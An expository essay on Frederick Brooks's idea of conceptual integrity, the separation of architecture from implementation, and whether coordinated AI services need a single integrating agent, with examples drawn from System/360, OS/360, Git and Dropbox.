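# Conceptual Integrity, the Chief Architect, and Whether AI Services Need an Integrating Agent

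## Large designs, many makers, and the question about AI services

A system has conceptual integrity when all its parts reflect one set of design ideas. The American computer scientist Frederick P. Brooks Jr. made the idea well known in 1975. He argued that it matters more than anything else in the design of a large system, and that it is only possible if one person, or a very few, decide what the design includes. He called such a person the architect. Systems engineering, the discipline behind spacecraft and other machines with many interacting parts, gives a related job to a chief engineer, who is responsible for making the whole system work together. Companies now also divide large pieces of work among AI systems. It is an open question whether those systems also need an architect or chief engineer, and whether that would have to be another AI.

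Parts that are good individually can still make a bad whole. Suppose a company is about to launch a photo-editing program on monthly subscription. It has four AI services prepare the sales page, the terms of sale, the help desk's standard replies and the payment system, one each. Each service gets its own specification, and none of the specifications includes the refund terms. The sales page has to be short and persuasive, so it offers a full refund within 30 days. The terms of sale have to be lawful and guard against abuse, and they allow 14 days. The help desk's replies have to settle each complaint in a single message, so they offer a refund for the unused part of the month. The payment system has to block fraud, so it refunds only full payments, and only until day 14.

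A customer subscribes on 1 March and asks for her money back on the 20th. She should get all of it according to the sales page and none of it under the terms of sale. The help desk offers her about a third, and the payment system cannot pay her even that.

An inspector who checked the four pieces one at a time would pass all four, because 30 days and 14 days are both sensible refund policies. The company just needed to choose one. A better copywriter would have written a better sales page with the same 30 days on it. The company could have prevented the conflict by setting the refund terms at the start and putting them in every specification, by having one person or one AI system read everything before the launch, or by giving the whole launch to a single AI system. Any of these would probably work for four short pieces. It is much less obvious what would work for a product with thousands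 of parts, where nobody may be able to list in advance all the points on which the parts could clash.

### Architecture and implementation

Brooks came to the problem as a manager at IBM. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Frederick P. Brooks Jr*, he managed System/360, a new family of computers, from 1961 to 1964, and then its operating system, OS/360, until 1965. System/360 was the most important product in IBM's history up to that time, according to the Computer History Museum. Brooks then founded the computer science department at the University of North Carolina, and in 1975 he published *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing large software projects.

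In the book's fourth chapter, *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, he distinguished architecture from implementation, two jobs that are easily confused. Architecture, in his sense, is the complete specification of what the user of a system sees and can do. For a computer, that is the programming manual. For a compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, it is the language manual. For a large system, it is all the manuals a user must consult to get the whole job done. Implementation is how the builders make the system do what the architecture specifies.

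Brooks took his example from Gerrit Blaauw, a fellow designer of System/360. The architecture of a clock consists of its face, its hands and its winding knob. A child who has learned these can tell the time as easily from a wristwatch as from a church tower, although the mechanisms inside have little in common. Many different mechanisms can drive the hands and keep them accurate, and the child does not need to know which are used.

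Computers work the same way. IBM implemented the single System/360 architecture quite differently in each of some nine models, and programmers could rely on the same manual for all of them. One implementation can also support several architectures. The Model 30's circuits and memory implemented four at different times, including that of an older IBM computer, the 1401. In software, the published Fortran standard was an architecture that many different compilers could implement.

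Many programmers today use "architecture" for the way a program is divided into modules. Brooks counted module boundaries as implementation, because for him architecture was what the user can see. The customer can see the refund period, so it belongs to the architecture of the product launch. The route by which the money returns to her card belongs to the implementation, and the company could change it without her noticing. The company had hired its four services as implementers, but because nobody had settled the refund terms, each service also made its own architectural decision about them.

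Brooks separated architecture from implementation because schedules call for many people, while he believed a design must come from "one mind, or from a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". If a few people write the architecture, a large team can implement it without having to agree about the concepts.

### Interfaces and integration

Engineers call the place where separately made parts meet an interface. *Interface (glossary)* (2025), from the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives the standard definition, "a shared boundary between two functional units". *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Vipavetz, Price and colleagues, 2016) adds that each interface has a source, a destination and some means by which the two sides interact. For example, the people who make lamps and the people who wire houses never need to speak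 to one another, because both work to the same agreed socket shape and voltage. An interface can also be a flow of heat, a data format or a rule of logic. In the refund case, the interface between the terms of sale and the payment system is a single number, the last day on which a customer can get her money back. Brooks's "user interface" is the boundary between the whole system and the person who uses it.

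Integration is making separately built parts work together, which includes settling conflicts and trade-offs between them. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook describes the process. Engineers first confirm that each part they receive has been validated, meaning shown to meet the expectations agreed with customers and other stakeholders, including its interface requirements. They then assemble the parts from the bottom up in a planned order, and test each assembly before adding it to a larger one. They look partly for harmful behaviour that appears only when the parts are combined. The handbook applies the same process to services, plans and requirements as well as hardware and software, so it covers a product launch.

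Assembly is the late, visible part of integration. In NASA's account, integration begins while engineers are still forming the concept of the system and continues until they retire it, because the parts affect one another throughout. Much of the work is balancing the parts, because the best version of one can be bad for the whole, and then someone has to hold that part back. For example, a marketing team would like a long refund period and a finance team a short one. Both are right about their own business, so checking each team's work against its own aims cannot settle how long the period should be.

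### AI services, agents and coordinators

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and then stops. The concept comes mostly from K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns it in another language, and is then finished. The task is bounded, as are the time and resources for it, but the system's knowledge need not be, since a good translator of chemistry papers has to know a lot of chemistry.

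Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, is that AI could reach general and even superhuman ability as a growing collection of such services, including services that develop new ones. People could then use the collection to build an AI agent with broad goals of its own, but they would not need such an agent to get the collection's benefits.

Most of today's AI services run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is the text it has been given, including the instructions, any supplied documents, and the record of the work so far. The service that wrote the sales page could not have matched its offer to the terms of sale, because the terms were not in its context.

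A model's context has a limited size, and the model recalls what is in it less accurately as the number of tokens grows. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this effect, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the way these models work. Every token can bear on every other, so a context of *n* tokens holds *n*² pairs. A thousand tokens make a million pairs, and a hundred thousand make ten billion. On long jobs, engineers have the model summarise its context and carry on from the summary, or keep notes in a file that it can reread. Both methods lose information, and Anthropic warns that a summary that cuts too much can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

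An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Anthropic briefly defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop on its own. The model looks at the situation, picks an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and uses it to pick the next action. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives a similar definition in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, and includes the ability to adapt to changing circumstances.

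Agents and services overlap. Suppose the company asks an AI system to find out what refund terms its competitors offer. The system decides which sites to open and when it has seen enough, then hands over a table and stops. It is an agent that has performed a bounded service. Drexler treats agents as one class of products that provide services. The dispute is instead over a unified agent, meaning one AI agent with lasting goals of its own that plans and directs all the work.

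A coordinator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines or checks their results. It falls between the single service and the unified agent. In Anthropic's Research product, a lead agent gives parts of a question to specialised subagents, which work on them at the same time. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps the lead agent's context small, but the lead agent then works mostly from reports. A coordinator that had divided up the product launch would have noticed the four refund policies if the reports mentioned them, but not if each report read only "finished, meets specification". A coordinator also need not have lasting goals of its own, and Drexler counts coordinating other services as a service.

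### From Brooks to a unified agent

With these terms, we can state an argument from Brooks's view of design to a conclusion about AI.

1. Some large products need a coherent design, one with conceptual integrity, as well as correct parts.
2. Coherence comes only when one mind, or a few, hold the whole design.
3. What holds for human makers in this respect holds for AI services.
4. For AI services, the counterpart of one mind is a unified agent.

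*Conclusion:* to make products of that kind, AI services need a unified agent.

The first two premises come from Brooks, who was writing about teams of people. The other two extend his view to AI. If the argument is sound, Drexler's collection of services is incomplete, because some work would require the kind of agent he regards as optional. He expected general ability to be safer to obtain without such agents, so the argument matters for safety as well as for the quality of a product launch.

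The opening premise is weaker than Brooks's claim that conceptual integrity is the most important consideration in system design. It is only that, for some products, correct parts are not enough. The conclusion therefore covers only those products and leaves open how many there are. A person could accept it and still think that most of what AI services do needs no common design.

Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "only". Plenty of engineers would agree that a single good architect is one way to get a coherent design. The argument requires that there be no other way, such as having everyone accept a set of rules at the start and then letting the makers of the parts work without consulting one another. The phrase "hold the whole design" is also somewhat ambiguous. On Brooks's definitions, the whole design would be the architecture, meaning everything the user sees, so one mind could hold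 it without knowing most of what goes on inside the machine.

Premise 3 extends the claim from people to AI services, and this could be wrong in either direction. Four copies of the same language model might make similar choices where four people would differ, and a program can give them all the same document instantly. But colleagues who share an office learn a good deal about each other's work without anyone arranging it, while a service has only the information about its neighbours that someone has put into its context.

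Even a reader who grants all of this may not accept premise 4. The counterpart of one mind could instead be a coordinator with a bounded task, an agent that reads all the finished work and settles the conflicts, or a person who decides the refund terms and tells everyone. Drexler rejects the premise outright. He thinks people have long assumed, mistakenly, that well-integrated general intelligence must take the form of a single agent.

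## What conceptual integrity is, and what it is not

Brooks never formally defined conceptual integrity. The nearest he came was in *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, where he preferred a system that leaves out certain improvements in order to "reflect one set of design ideas" over one that contains "many good but independent and uncoordinated ideas". Conceptual integrity is the quality he thought the first system had and the second lacked.

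A system with conceptual integrity may therefore do less than it could have done. Brooks held that even a good feature is "best left out" if it does not fit the system's basic concepts. If designers find many important ideas that do not fit, he advised them to scrap the system and start again with different basic concepts.

He also required every part to reflect "the same balancing of desiderata", meaning the same trade-offs between the designers' goals. In the refund example, each of the four services made its own trade-off between pleasing customers and protecting the company. Choosing 14 days for everyone would remove the contradiction, but the product would have conceptual integrity only if the company made a similar trade-off on free trials, upgrades and cancellations, so that a customer who knew the refund terms would not be surprised by the rest.

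### Function and conceptual complexity

Brooks valued conceptual integrity because he thought it made systems easy to use. A programming system, such as an operating system with its compilers, saves its users work by offering ready-made functions, but they have to learn those functions first. Brooks estimated that the external description of a programming system is ten to twenty times as long as that of the computer itself. A user saves time overall only if the time she gains in telling the computer what to do exceeds the time she loses in learning, remembering and searching manuals. Brooks concluded that the ultimate test of a design is the ratio of function to conceptual complexity, which is roughly how much a user can do for each idea she has to learn.

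Brooks compared two operating systems of his day. The builders of OS/360 thought it the finest ever because it could do the most. The builders of the PDP-10 time-sharing system, which let several people use one computer at once, thought theirs the finest because it was simple and had few concepts, though it could do far less. Brooks thought each group had aimed at only half of the goal.

The ratio does not work as literal arithmetic. Suppose one system offers 1,000 functions and requires users to learn 500 concepts, and another offers 20 functions and requires 10 concepts. Both have a ratio of 2, but the smaller system does not help someone who needs a function it lacks. Brooks also did not explain how to count functions or concepts. His other formulation is easier to apply: of two systems with the same level of function, the better one lets the user specify things more simply and straightforwardly.

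A design with few concepts can still lack conceptual integrity if it isn't straightforward to use. Brooks's examples were two programming languages, Calvin Mooers's TRAC and Algol 68. Both had few elementary concepts but often forced programmers to combine them in involved and unexpected ways. A calculator with a subtraction key and no addition key would have a similar problem. It would have one concept fewer than an ordinary calculator and could do the same sums, but to add 3 to 5, its owner would have to learn the trick of working out 0 − 3 and subtracting the result from 5. Programmers in TRAC or Algol 68 likewise had to learn many idioms on top of the elements and the rules for combining them.

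### Correctness, style, compatibility and modularity

A system can work reliably and still lack conceptual integrity. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) judged that OS/360 had by then become quite reliable, reasonably efficient and very versatile. But he thought any user would quickly notice how much better it should be, and traced most of its flaws to the design period of 1964 and 1965. Years of repairs had made it dependable without improving its design. A system can also have conceptual integrity and be unreliable, just as a clock with a clear face can run ten minutes slow.

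Consistency of style is easy to confuse with conceptual integrity. In course notes on software design, Bill Griswold described conceptual integrity as being able to tell, anywhere in a system, that you are looking at part of the same overall design, down to the code's formatting and names. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this "stylistic uniformity" in *Conceptual Design of Software* (2013), and thinks it is desirable but different from conceptual integrity.

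Facebook's reaction buttons illustrate the difference. They are a matching set, and people use them all in the same way. Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Software Meaningful* that users understood a "like" as a vote to show the post to more people, but could not tell whether clicking the angry face was a vote for the post or against it. For some years, Facebook counted an angry click as a sign of interest with five times the weight of a like, so people who clicked it because a post angered them were helping to promote that post.

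Brooks did not separate style from conceptual integrity so sharply. In *Esthetics and Style in Technical Design*, a chapter of his later book *The Design of Design*, he counted a consistent style as one component of conceptual integrity, even if only its "dress", and thought that integrity in the overall structure mattered more. On either view, a consistent style, such as matching buttons, is not enough for conceptual integrity.

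Two programs can also be compatible at their interface but built on conflicting ideas. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, keeps a public key, which others may read, and a private key, which must stay secret, in the same directory. Its designers assumed the Unix file system, where each file has its own permissions, so keeping the keys together is safe. AFS, another file system, sets permissions for the whole directory instead. SSH has to read the public key before the user has logged in, so everyone must be able to read the directory. As Jackson points out, a user who installs her keys on AFS in the standard way therefore exposes the private key too. SSH can find and open its files on AFS, so a simple test of the interface would succeed even though the two programs are built on different ideas of what a permission applies to.

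Modularity does not guarantee conceptual integrity either. In 2013, Google added categories to Gmail to sort incoming messages automatically, but Gmail already had labels, some of which the program assigned itself. Jackson (2015), in *Towards a theory of conceptual design for software*, uses this as an example of two concepts with one purpose. Small differences between them also confused people. For example, users could sort the inbox into tabs by category but not by label. Even if Google's programmers had put categories in a separate module with a clean interface, users would still have had two overlapping ways to do one thing. Conversely, a system can have conceptual integrity without modularity, as a clock can have a simple, coherent face and a tangled mechanism.

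Meng and colleagues use "modular" in a more demanding sense. They require code to be divided into components that have well-defined interfaces and that each represent a piece of functionality that makes sense by itself. On that definition, modularity requires some of what Brooks meant by conceptual integrity.

A coherent design can still be a bad one. Jackson's 2013 paper describes how Apple Mail kept deleted messages, drafts and sent messages in folders much like those that users made for themselves. The designers applied the idea of a folder consistently, but it was not good enough for the trash. The program recorded when a message was sent or received but not when it was deleted, so a user who deleted an old message by accident could not sort the trash by time of deletion to find it. A chief architect who chose the wrong set of design ideas would spread the mistake through the whole product.

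### Attempts to make the notion precise

Brooks and Blaauw tried to be more exact in *Computer Architecture* (1997), and Brooks summarised the result in *Esthetics and Style in Technical Design*. They held that a good architecture is consistent, meaning that someone who knows part of the system can predict the rest. For example, once a computer's designers decide to include a square-root operation, almost everything else about the operation should follow. It should use the same number formats and rounding as the other floating-point operations, and treat the square root of a negative number much as the computer treats division by zero.

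From consistency they derived three principles:

- *Orthogonality:* do not link what is independent. An alarm clock with a lighted face would break this rule if the alarm rang only when the light was on.
- *Propriety:* do not introduce what is immaterial. Drivers need to steer and to control their speed, but they have to shift gears only because of how the car works inside.
- *Generality:* do not restrict what is inherent. The designers of the Intel 8080A processor included an operation for restarting after an interruption, but made it general enough that programmers found another use for it, which became the most common one.

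With these principles, a designer can examine one feature at a time, which is hard to do with the phrase "one set of design ideas". But to apply them she must already know what the system is for, since a racing driver, for example, may not agree that shifting gears is immaterial. The principles can also conflict or be taken too far. Jackson uses Apple Mail's very general treatment of the trash as a warning against over-generalisation.

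Jackson's answer was to make designers state their purposes. He developed the theory in the 2015 essay and later in a book, *The Essence of Software* (2021). A concept, in his sense, is a piece of functionality, such as the trash, the paragraph style or the label, that a designer introduces to serve a particular purpose. For each concept, the designer writes down the purpose in a short phrase and an "operational principle", a typical scenario in which the concept achieves it. She checks the concepts against four criteria: each concept should have a purpose, no two should have the same purpose, none should serve two purposes, and variants of one concept should behave alike. She also looks for misfits, which are scenarios in which the concept fails to serve its purpose.

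One of his cases is deletion in Dropbox, a service that syncs shared files across several people's computers. Suppose Alice shares a folder with Bob, and Bob deletes it because he is short of space. The folder disappears from Bob's computer, but Alice keeps hers. If Alice puts a second folder inside the shared one and Bob deletes that for the same reason, it disappears for Alice as well. Bob's action is the same in both cases, but the result depends on where the folder is.

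Jackson then asks what purpose deletion serves in each position. Deleting the outer folder lets Bob make room by no longer sharing it, while deleting the inner folder lets him help Alice clear out things that neither of them needs. Deletion in Dropbox thus serves two purposes, which breaks the third criterion. Jackson suspects this is partly why so many people report accidentally deleting shared folders. The fix would be to separate the purposes, perhaps with one action for leaving a folder and another for removing it for everyone. The designers had a reasonable motive, since they wanted to build Dropbox on concepts people already knew from ordinary file systems.

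This is more useful than saying that the parts of a design should fit together, because two people who disagree about Dropbox can at least identify the purpose or scenario they disagree about. But the theory does not specify the purposes, so an analyst who chooses different ones can reach a different verdict.

Jackson criticises the "stash" in Git, the program many programmers use to record and combine changes to shared code. The stash holds unfinished work, and he thinks it exists only to make up for the unwanted effects of switching between parallel lines of work, called branches, when some of the work is unfinished. With Santiago Perez De Rosso, he redesigned Git on his principles as Gitless. *The Essence of Git* (2026) applies the same method to the concepts at Git's core but assigns them other purposes, because it treats that core as a general framework for sharing data directly between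 computers. Jackson regards the four criteria as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good design. *Establishing tool support for a concept DSL* (2025) called the approach "still in its infancy", with little literature so far.

### Measuring conceptual integrity

*Software Conceptual Integrity* (Exman, 2018) reports that Rick Kazman estimated conceptual integrity by counting the basic patterns a system uses, reasoning that a coherent system does similar things in similar ways and so needs few patterns. This measure would probably catch a program that saves files in five different ways, but it would also favour the calculator without an addition key.

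Iaakov Exman, of the Jerusalem College of Engineering, proposed a more elaborate method based on linear algebra. He describes a system by a matrix, with a column for each part and a row for each function, and writes a 1 where the part provides the function. He gives a small example for a cash machine:

| | Bank account | Checking account | Savings account | Touch screen | Security unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
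| Open account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw or deposit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate interest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Touch to choose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypt message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s fall into separate blocks along the diagonal. The three kinds of account form one block, and the touch screen and the security unit each form another, so the system has three modules. If the touch screen also encrypted messages, the bottom row would contain another 1, and the last two modules would merge. Exman also requires the columns to be linearly independent, which rules out two parts that provide exactly the same functions.

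This gives a definite meaning to part of what Brooks wanted, mainly orthogonality. But Gmail's labels and categories would pass the test of independence. They did slightly different things, so their columns would differ, and two different columns of 0s and 1s are linearly independent unless one is all 0s. The matrix also doesn't show whether a folder is the right idea for deleted mail. Exman treats the choice of concepts as a separate phase of design, for which the mathematics is less mature. His paper is theoretical, and he did not test with users whether systems that score well are easier to learn.

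*An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) examined aliases, the shortcuts that people define for commands they type. Some Git users had defined an alias that stashes their unfinished work, fetches their colleagues' changes and then restores the work. Others had a similar one for switching branches. The study treats these aliases as signs of a flaw in Git's concepts, because users had built an action that Git should have offered. This evidence comes from real use, but it is indirect. Many aliases only save typing, and users too confused to define any don't appear in the data.

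*Towards a theory of software design* (Jackson, 2016) presented a survey that came closer to what Brooks and Blaauw had in mind. It asked Dropbox users at MIT to predict what would happen when they deleted a shared folder or a folder inside one, and compared people with good, average and poor knowledge of the product. If a design is consistent when people can predict the rest of it from a part, then wrong predictions measure inconsistency fairly directly. Researchers could extend the method by teaching people half of each of two products that do the same things, then testing them on the other half. It would still be hard to separate the quality of the design from what people had learned elsewhere, since someone used to Unix will guess differently from someone who has only used a phone.

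Jackson doubts that experiments will settle much here. In 2013, he complained that empirical studies in software engineering often had inexperienced students working on toy systems, which gave "a spurious sense of validation". He argued that researchers should be willing to judge ideas by the quality of the reasoning. His objection to toy systems is fair, because conceptual integrity matters most in large ones. But he picked his own cases to illustrate his theory, so they cannot show how common such flaws are or how much harm they do.

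If there is no accepted measure, a claim that one design has more conceptual integrity than another rests on expert judgement or a substitute measure. Reasonable substitutes include the number of contradictions between parts, the amount of duplicated function, how often users wrongly predict the design's behaviour, and the effort needed for a later change. Each captures only some of what Brooks meant. The usual measure in software, the share of tests a program passes, mostly measures correctness, so an experiment that counts only correct parts gives little evidence about whether a way of organising work produces coherent designs.

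### Which products need it

Premise 1 of the argument is that some large products need a coherent design as well as correct parts. In the opening chapter of his book, Brooks distinguished a program that its author runs on her own machine from a "programming product", which anybody can run, test, repair and extend. He estimated that turning a program into a product at least triples its cost, as does making it a component of a larger system, and that doing both multiplies the cost by nine. The extra money pays for general-purpose code, testing, documentation and well-defined interfaces, which the author could often do without because she already knows how her program works. Conceptual integrity similarly matters when people have to learn a product they did not make, or change it years later.

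Git is evidence that confusing concepts make software harder to use. *WatChat* (2024), on a tool that explains Git's surprising behaviour, cites studies in which users typically dreaded Git because they feared losing their work for good. Others identified the lack of a mental model as a major barrier to using it. But people use Git anyway. GitHub, a code-sharing site built around Git, reported 180 million users in 2025, according to *The Essence of Git*. OS/360 also came into widespread use, as Brooks acknowledged. So the premise is false if "need" means that a product without conceptual integrity will fail in the market, but plausible if it means that users will otherwise spend more time learning and make more mistakes.

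For products that people must change, the main evidence is from OS/360. Brooks wrote that its lack of conceptual integrity made the system far more costly to build and change, and he estimated that this added a year to debugging. He was in a good position to judge and was blaming his own decision, but this is one manager's estimate, and nobody built a coherent OS/360 for comparison. Git's history is at least consistent with his view. Its users complain mostly about the commands, while its core method of storing data has stayed essentially the same through years of changes to the program.

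Plenty of work does not need conceptual integrity. Suppose an AI service translates 500 letters from different senders to different recipients. Nobody reads more than one letter, and no letter depends on another, so each translation only needs to be good on its own. If the service instead translates a 500-page repair manual, a mechanic who has learned the word for a valve on page 10 will expect the same word on page 400. The amount of text may be similar, but the manual's readers use what they learned from one part to understand another.

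It can be hard to tell which kind of work one has. The help desk's replies all depend on the same refund terms, and customers can compare them, though the replies may look unrelated. They may still need only a few shared facts, which is much less than a shared design. An operating system needs a shared design because its users combine its functions in ways the makers did not foresee, and other programmers will add to it after the makers have left.

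Premise 1 is therefore probably true, although the evidence for it is individual cases and the estimates of experienced designers. That is too little to establish Brooks's stronger claim that nothing matters more in system design than conceptual integrity.

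## Brooks's argument that a design must come from one mind or a few

Brooks argued that a system is easy to use if the user can learn it as one set of ideas, so its designers must have worked from one set of ideas. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, he concluded that the design has to come from one mind, or from a very small number that agree. He argued carefully that users need a coherent system, but said less about why a larger group could not design one. Most of his reasons for that are in his other chapters, on communication, manuals and his own mistakes.

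One reason is that the user is a single person. In *The Design of Design*, Brooks (2010) held that if one architect can't master a user interface, one user can't either. He recalled reviewing the Future Series, IBM's intended successor to System/360. One architect spent an hour explaining how the machines would address memory, another spent an hour on instruction sequencing, and others followed with further parts. Brooks admired the ideas but was soon overwhelmed, so he asked to speak to the architect who understood it all, but there wasn't one. He decided that the project was doomed, and the 800-page user manual confirmed it for him.

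This is a good argument that one person should be able to understand the whole design, but it doesn't show that one person must have thought of it. A committee could write a short, clear manual, and an editor could cut whatever she couldn't follow. Few users need all of a large system. For example, a clerk can run the payroll program without opening the Fortran manual.

### Pairs and conventions

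Another reason is the time it takes to reach agreement. If every worker's part has to fit every other worker's part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people and 11,175 for 150. If each pair needs half an hour a week, each person would spend 4.5 hours a week talking in the group of 10 and 74.5 hours in the group of 150, which would leave no time to write code. Brooks used this reasoning to support the claim he named Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

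Suppose the programmers don't talk and each makes a sensible choice. Twenty of them write one command each for the same program, and each has to decide which key cancels the command. If each has an 80% chance of picking the most common key, the chance that all 20 pick it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so at least one command will almost certainly differ from the rest. Better judgement doesn't help enough if there are many such decisions. If each programmer had a 99% chance, all 20 would agree on any one decision about 82% of the time, but they would agree on all of 50 decisions only about once in 23,000 tries.

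These figures are too pessimistic because they treat the programmers' choices as independent, when colleagues share training and copy one another. Brooks described a competition during the design of System/360, in which the architects split into 13 teams of one to three and each team sketched a design under the same rules. The two sketches he judged best were surprisingly alike, although those teams had not communicated. But they differed on whether a byte should have six bits or eight, and settling that took the longest debate of the design process.

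The programmers could also avoid the mismatch without a chief architect by voting on the cancel key, or tossing a coin, and writing down the result. The arithmetic therefore supports having one rule per convention. To justify having one designer, Brooks also needs the claim that there are too many conventions for anyone to list in advance.

Brooks made roughly that claim when he described how IBM wrote the System/360 manual. He said that turning ideas into exact definitions takes many small decisions that don't deserve a full debate, such as how the computer should set a code after each operation to record the outcome. He wanted only one or two people to write the text so that these decisions would all follow the same principle. In 2010 he added that a designer working alone tends to make such decisions the same way every time, without noticing.

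This seems to be the best reason for wanting one mind, because people can only write rules for questions somebody has thought of. In the refund case, the company might well set the refund period in advance, but it probably would not specify whether the 14 days include the day of purchase, so each of the four services would have to guess.

### A few architects and many implementers

One person could not build the systems Brooks had in mind, and even a small team of excellent programmers might take too long. He cited a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst, a result that might lead a manager to keep only the best. OS/360, however, took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks supposed that ten excellent programmers might each do the work of seven mediocre ones, and that working in such a small group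 might make them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed 5,000 ÷ (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

Brooks's main answer was to separate architecture from implementation, which he called a vertical division of labour. In a horizontal division, each team designs and builds its own slice of the system, so every team makes decisions that the user will see. Under Brooks's scheme, the architects make those decisions for the whole system, so if there are 10 architects, only 45 pairs have to agree on them. The implementers still have to talk to one another about the inside of the system, but they can take what the user sees as given.

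Brooks also limited the architect's authority over builders. An architect should be able to suggest one way of implementing a feature, but should accept any other way that meets the objectives and be ready to give up credit for the suggestion. If a builder's estimate is too high, the architect can cut the design or propose something cheaper, but can't dictate how the builder does his job.

Brooks took a second answer from Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person cuts and the others help. Brooks imagined a team of ten. The surgeon designs the program, writes and tests the code, and writes the documentation. A copilot knows all the code and criticises the surgeon's ideas, but the surgeon decides. The others are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester, and an expert on the programming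 language. When two programmers each design half of a program, they have to bargain over matters such as whose half gets the spare memory. The surgeon and copilot avoid this because they don't divide the problem.

With 200 people in 20 surgical teams, only the 20 surgeons have to coordinate the design. They form 190 pairs, compared with 19,900 for all 200 people. Brooks still wanted a system architect above them to design the entire system from the top down.

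There was little evidence that surgical teams worked. IBM tried what Mills called a chief programmer team on a system for the New York Times, and F. Terry Baker described the trial in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1972. Brooks called the results "phenomenally good" but acknowledged that this was a single, small-scale test. The team used structured programming, a disciplined way of writing code, and a standard set of support tools as well as a chief programmer, so it is unclear how much the chief contributed. Talent is another possible explanation. Brooks thought a surgeon needed great talent and ten years' experience, and a team led by such a person might do well under most arrangements. He even said that a ten-person team can be effective however it is organised, provided the whole job is within its grasp.

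### Getting decisions to the implementers

On System/360, about ten architects had to keep a design consistent while about a thousand people built it. Their main tool was the manual, which had to describe everything the user sees and nothing else, because the implementers decided the rest. Although the ideas came from about ten people, only Blaauw and Andris Padegs wrote the text. Brooks particularly admired an appendix in which Blaauw listed the points the architects had deliberately left open, where models of the computer might behave differently.

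The architects also met for half a day every week with representatives of the implementers and the market planners. Anybody could propose a change, usually in writing before the meeting. If the group did not reach a consensus, the chief architect decided. An unhappy participant could appeal to the project manager, though few did. Once a year, the managers held a session of about two weeks to settle the remaining complaints, typically around 200. Each night of the session, the staff revised the manual so that participants had the previous day's decisions at their seats in the morning.

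The manual could not answer every question, so Brooks wanted puzzled implementers to telephone the responsible architect instead of guessing. The architect logged each question and answer. Every week, the architects combined their logs and sent copies to all the users and implementers, so that each answer became a rule for everyone.

An independent testing group looked for places where the implementers had misunderstood the design. Building several models of the computer at once also helped IBM enforce the manual. When a single machine disagrees with its manual, people usually change the manual because that is cheaper. With several machines under construction, changing the manual would have meant altering all the machines that had followed it correctly.

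Distributing decisions this widely takes a lot of effort. On OS/360, each programmer had a copy of the entire project workbook, which contained the specifications, standards and memoranda. Within six months, it was about five feet thick, and some 150 pages of changes arrived each day. At two minutes a page, reading the changes would have taken a programmer five hours a day. The project moved the workbook to microfiche. Brooks later conceded to the computer scientist David Parnas that programmers did not need to see the inside of one another's parts.

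So even where a few people made the decisions, the implementers worked from a design record made up of the manual and the log. The designers could write down the small, consistent choices for others to follow. They were still needed to answer questions by telephone, because only someone who understood the design could extend it to cases nobody had foreseen.

### Ten architects or 150 implementers

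As manager of OS/360, Brooks had to decide who would write its external specifications, or architecture. The architecture manager had 10 good people and told Brooks that they could do the job properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the control program, the core of the operating system, had 150 people. He promised that they could write practical specifications on schedule, with the architects coordinating, and pointed out that his people would otherwise sit idle for ten months. The architecture manager answered that the larger group would also be three months late, and that its work would be much worse.

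Brooks gave the job of writing the specifications to the 150 implementers. They finished three months late, and the specifications were much worse. *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design* attributes his decision to the schedule and the appeal of putting all 150 to work. The architects would have needed 100 person-months. The implementers took the same ten months, which is up to 1,500 person-months if they did nothing else, and Brooks estimates that the decision also added a year of debugging.

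The architecture manager predicted the outcome, so Brooks's account of OS/360 doesn't rest only on hindsight, although he published it about a decade later and from memory. The closest thing to a control case is the System/360 hardware, where Brooks did separate architecture from implementation and was very pleased with the result. But he wrote that the hardware architects had two almost unprecedented advantages, enough time to work carefully and as much political power as the implementers. If the designers of OS/360 were too rushed, it might have turned out badly under any arrangement.

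The failed proposal also had the architects coordinate the work. If they did so as promised, overseeing what 150 people wrote was not enough, at least on that schedule. This is some evidence against the idea that a coordinator can replace an author, though it would be stronger if Brooks had reported whether the architects could reject the implementers' work. Brooks's alternative was a group of ten, so the episode supports design by "a few" but not by "one mind".

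### The implementers' objections

Brooks took seriously the complaint that he was creating an aristocracy. He agreed that there must be few architects and that someone has to control the concepts, but he denied that the architects got all the creative work. He argued that implementers have as much room for invention as architects, and that the product's cost and speed depend mostly on the implementers, while its ease of use depends mostly on the architect. Brooks also thought a fixed architecture helped implementers concentrate. A Cornell group building a compiler for the programming language PL/I decided to leave the language unchanged because debating improvements would have taken all their effort.

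This answers the worry that implementers will be bored, but it does not show that they or the users get a fair say. In 2010, Brooks acknowledged that some writers defend participatory design as a matter of social justice, on the grounds that people should help design the things they use. He agreed in the case of buildings, where the designer can meet the future occupants. For a mass-market product, he thought that only a small sample of users could take part and that the designer's vision would still have to guide what they said.

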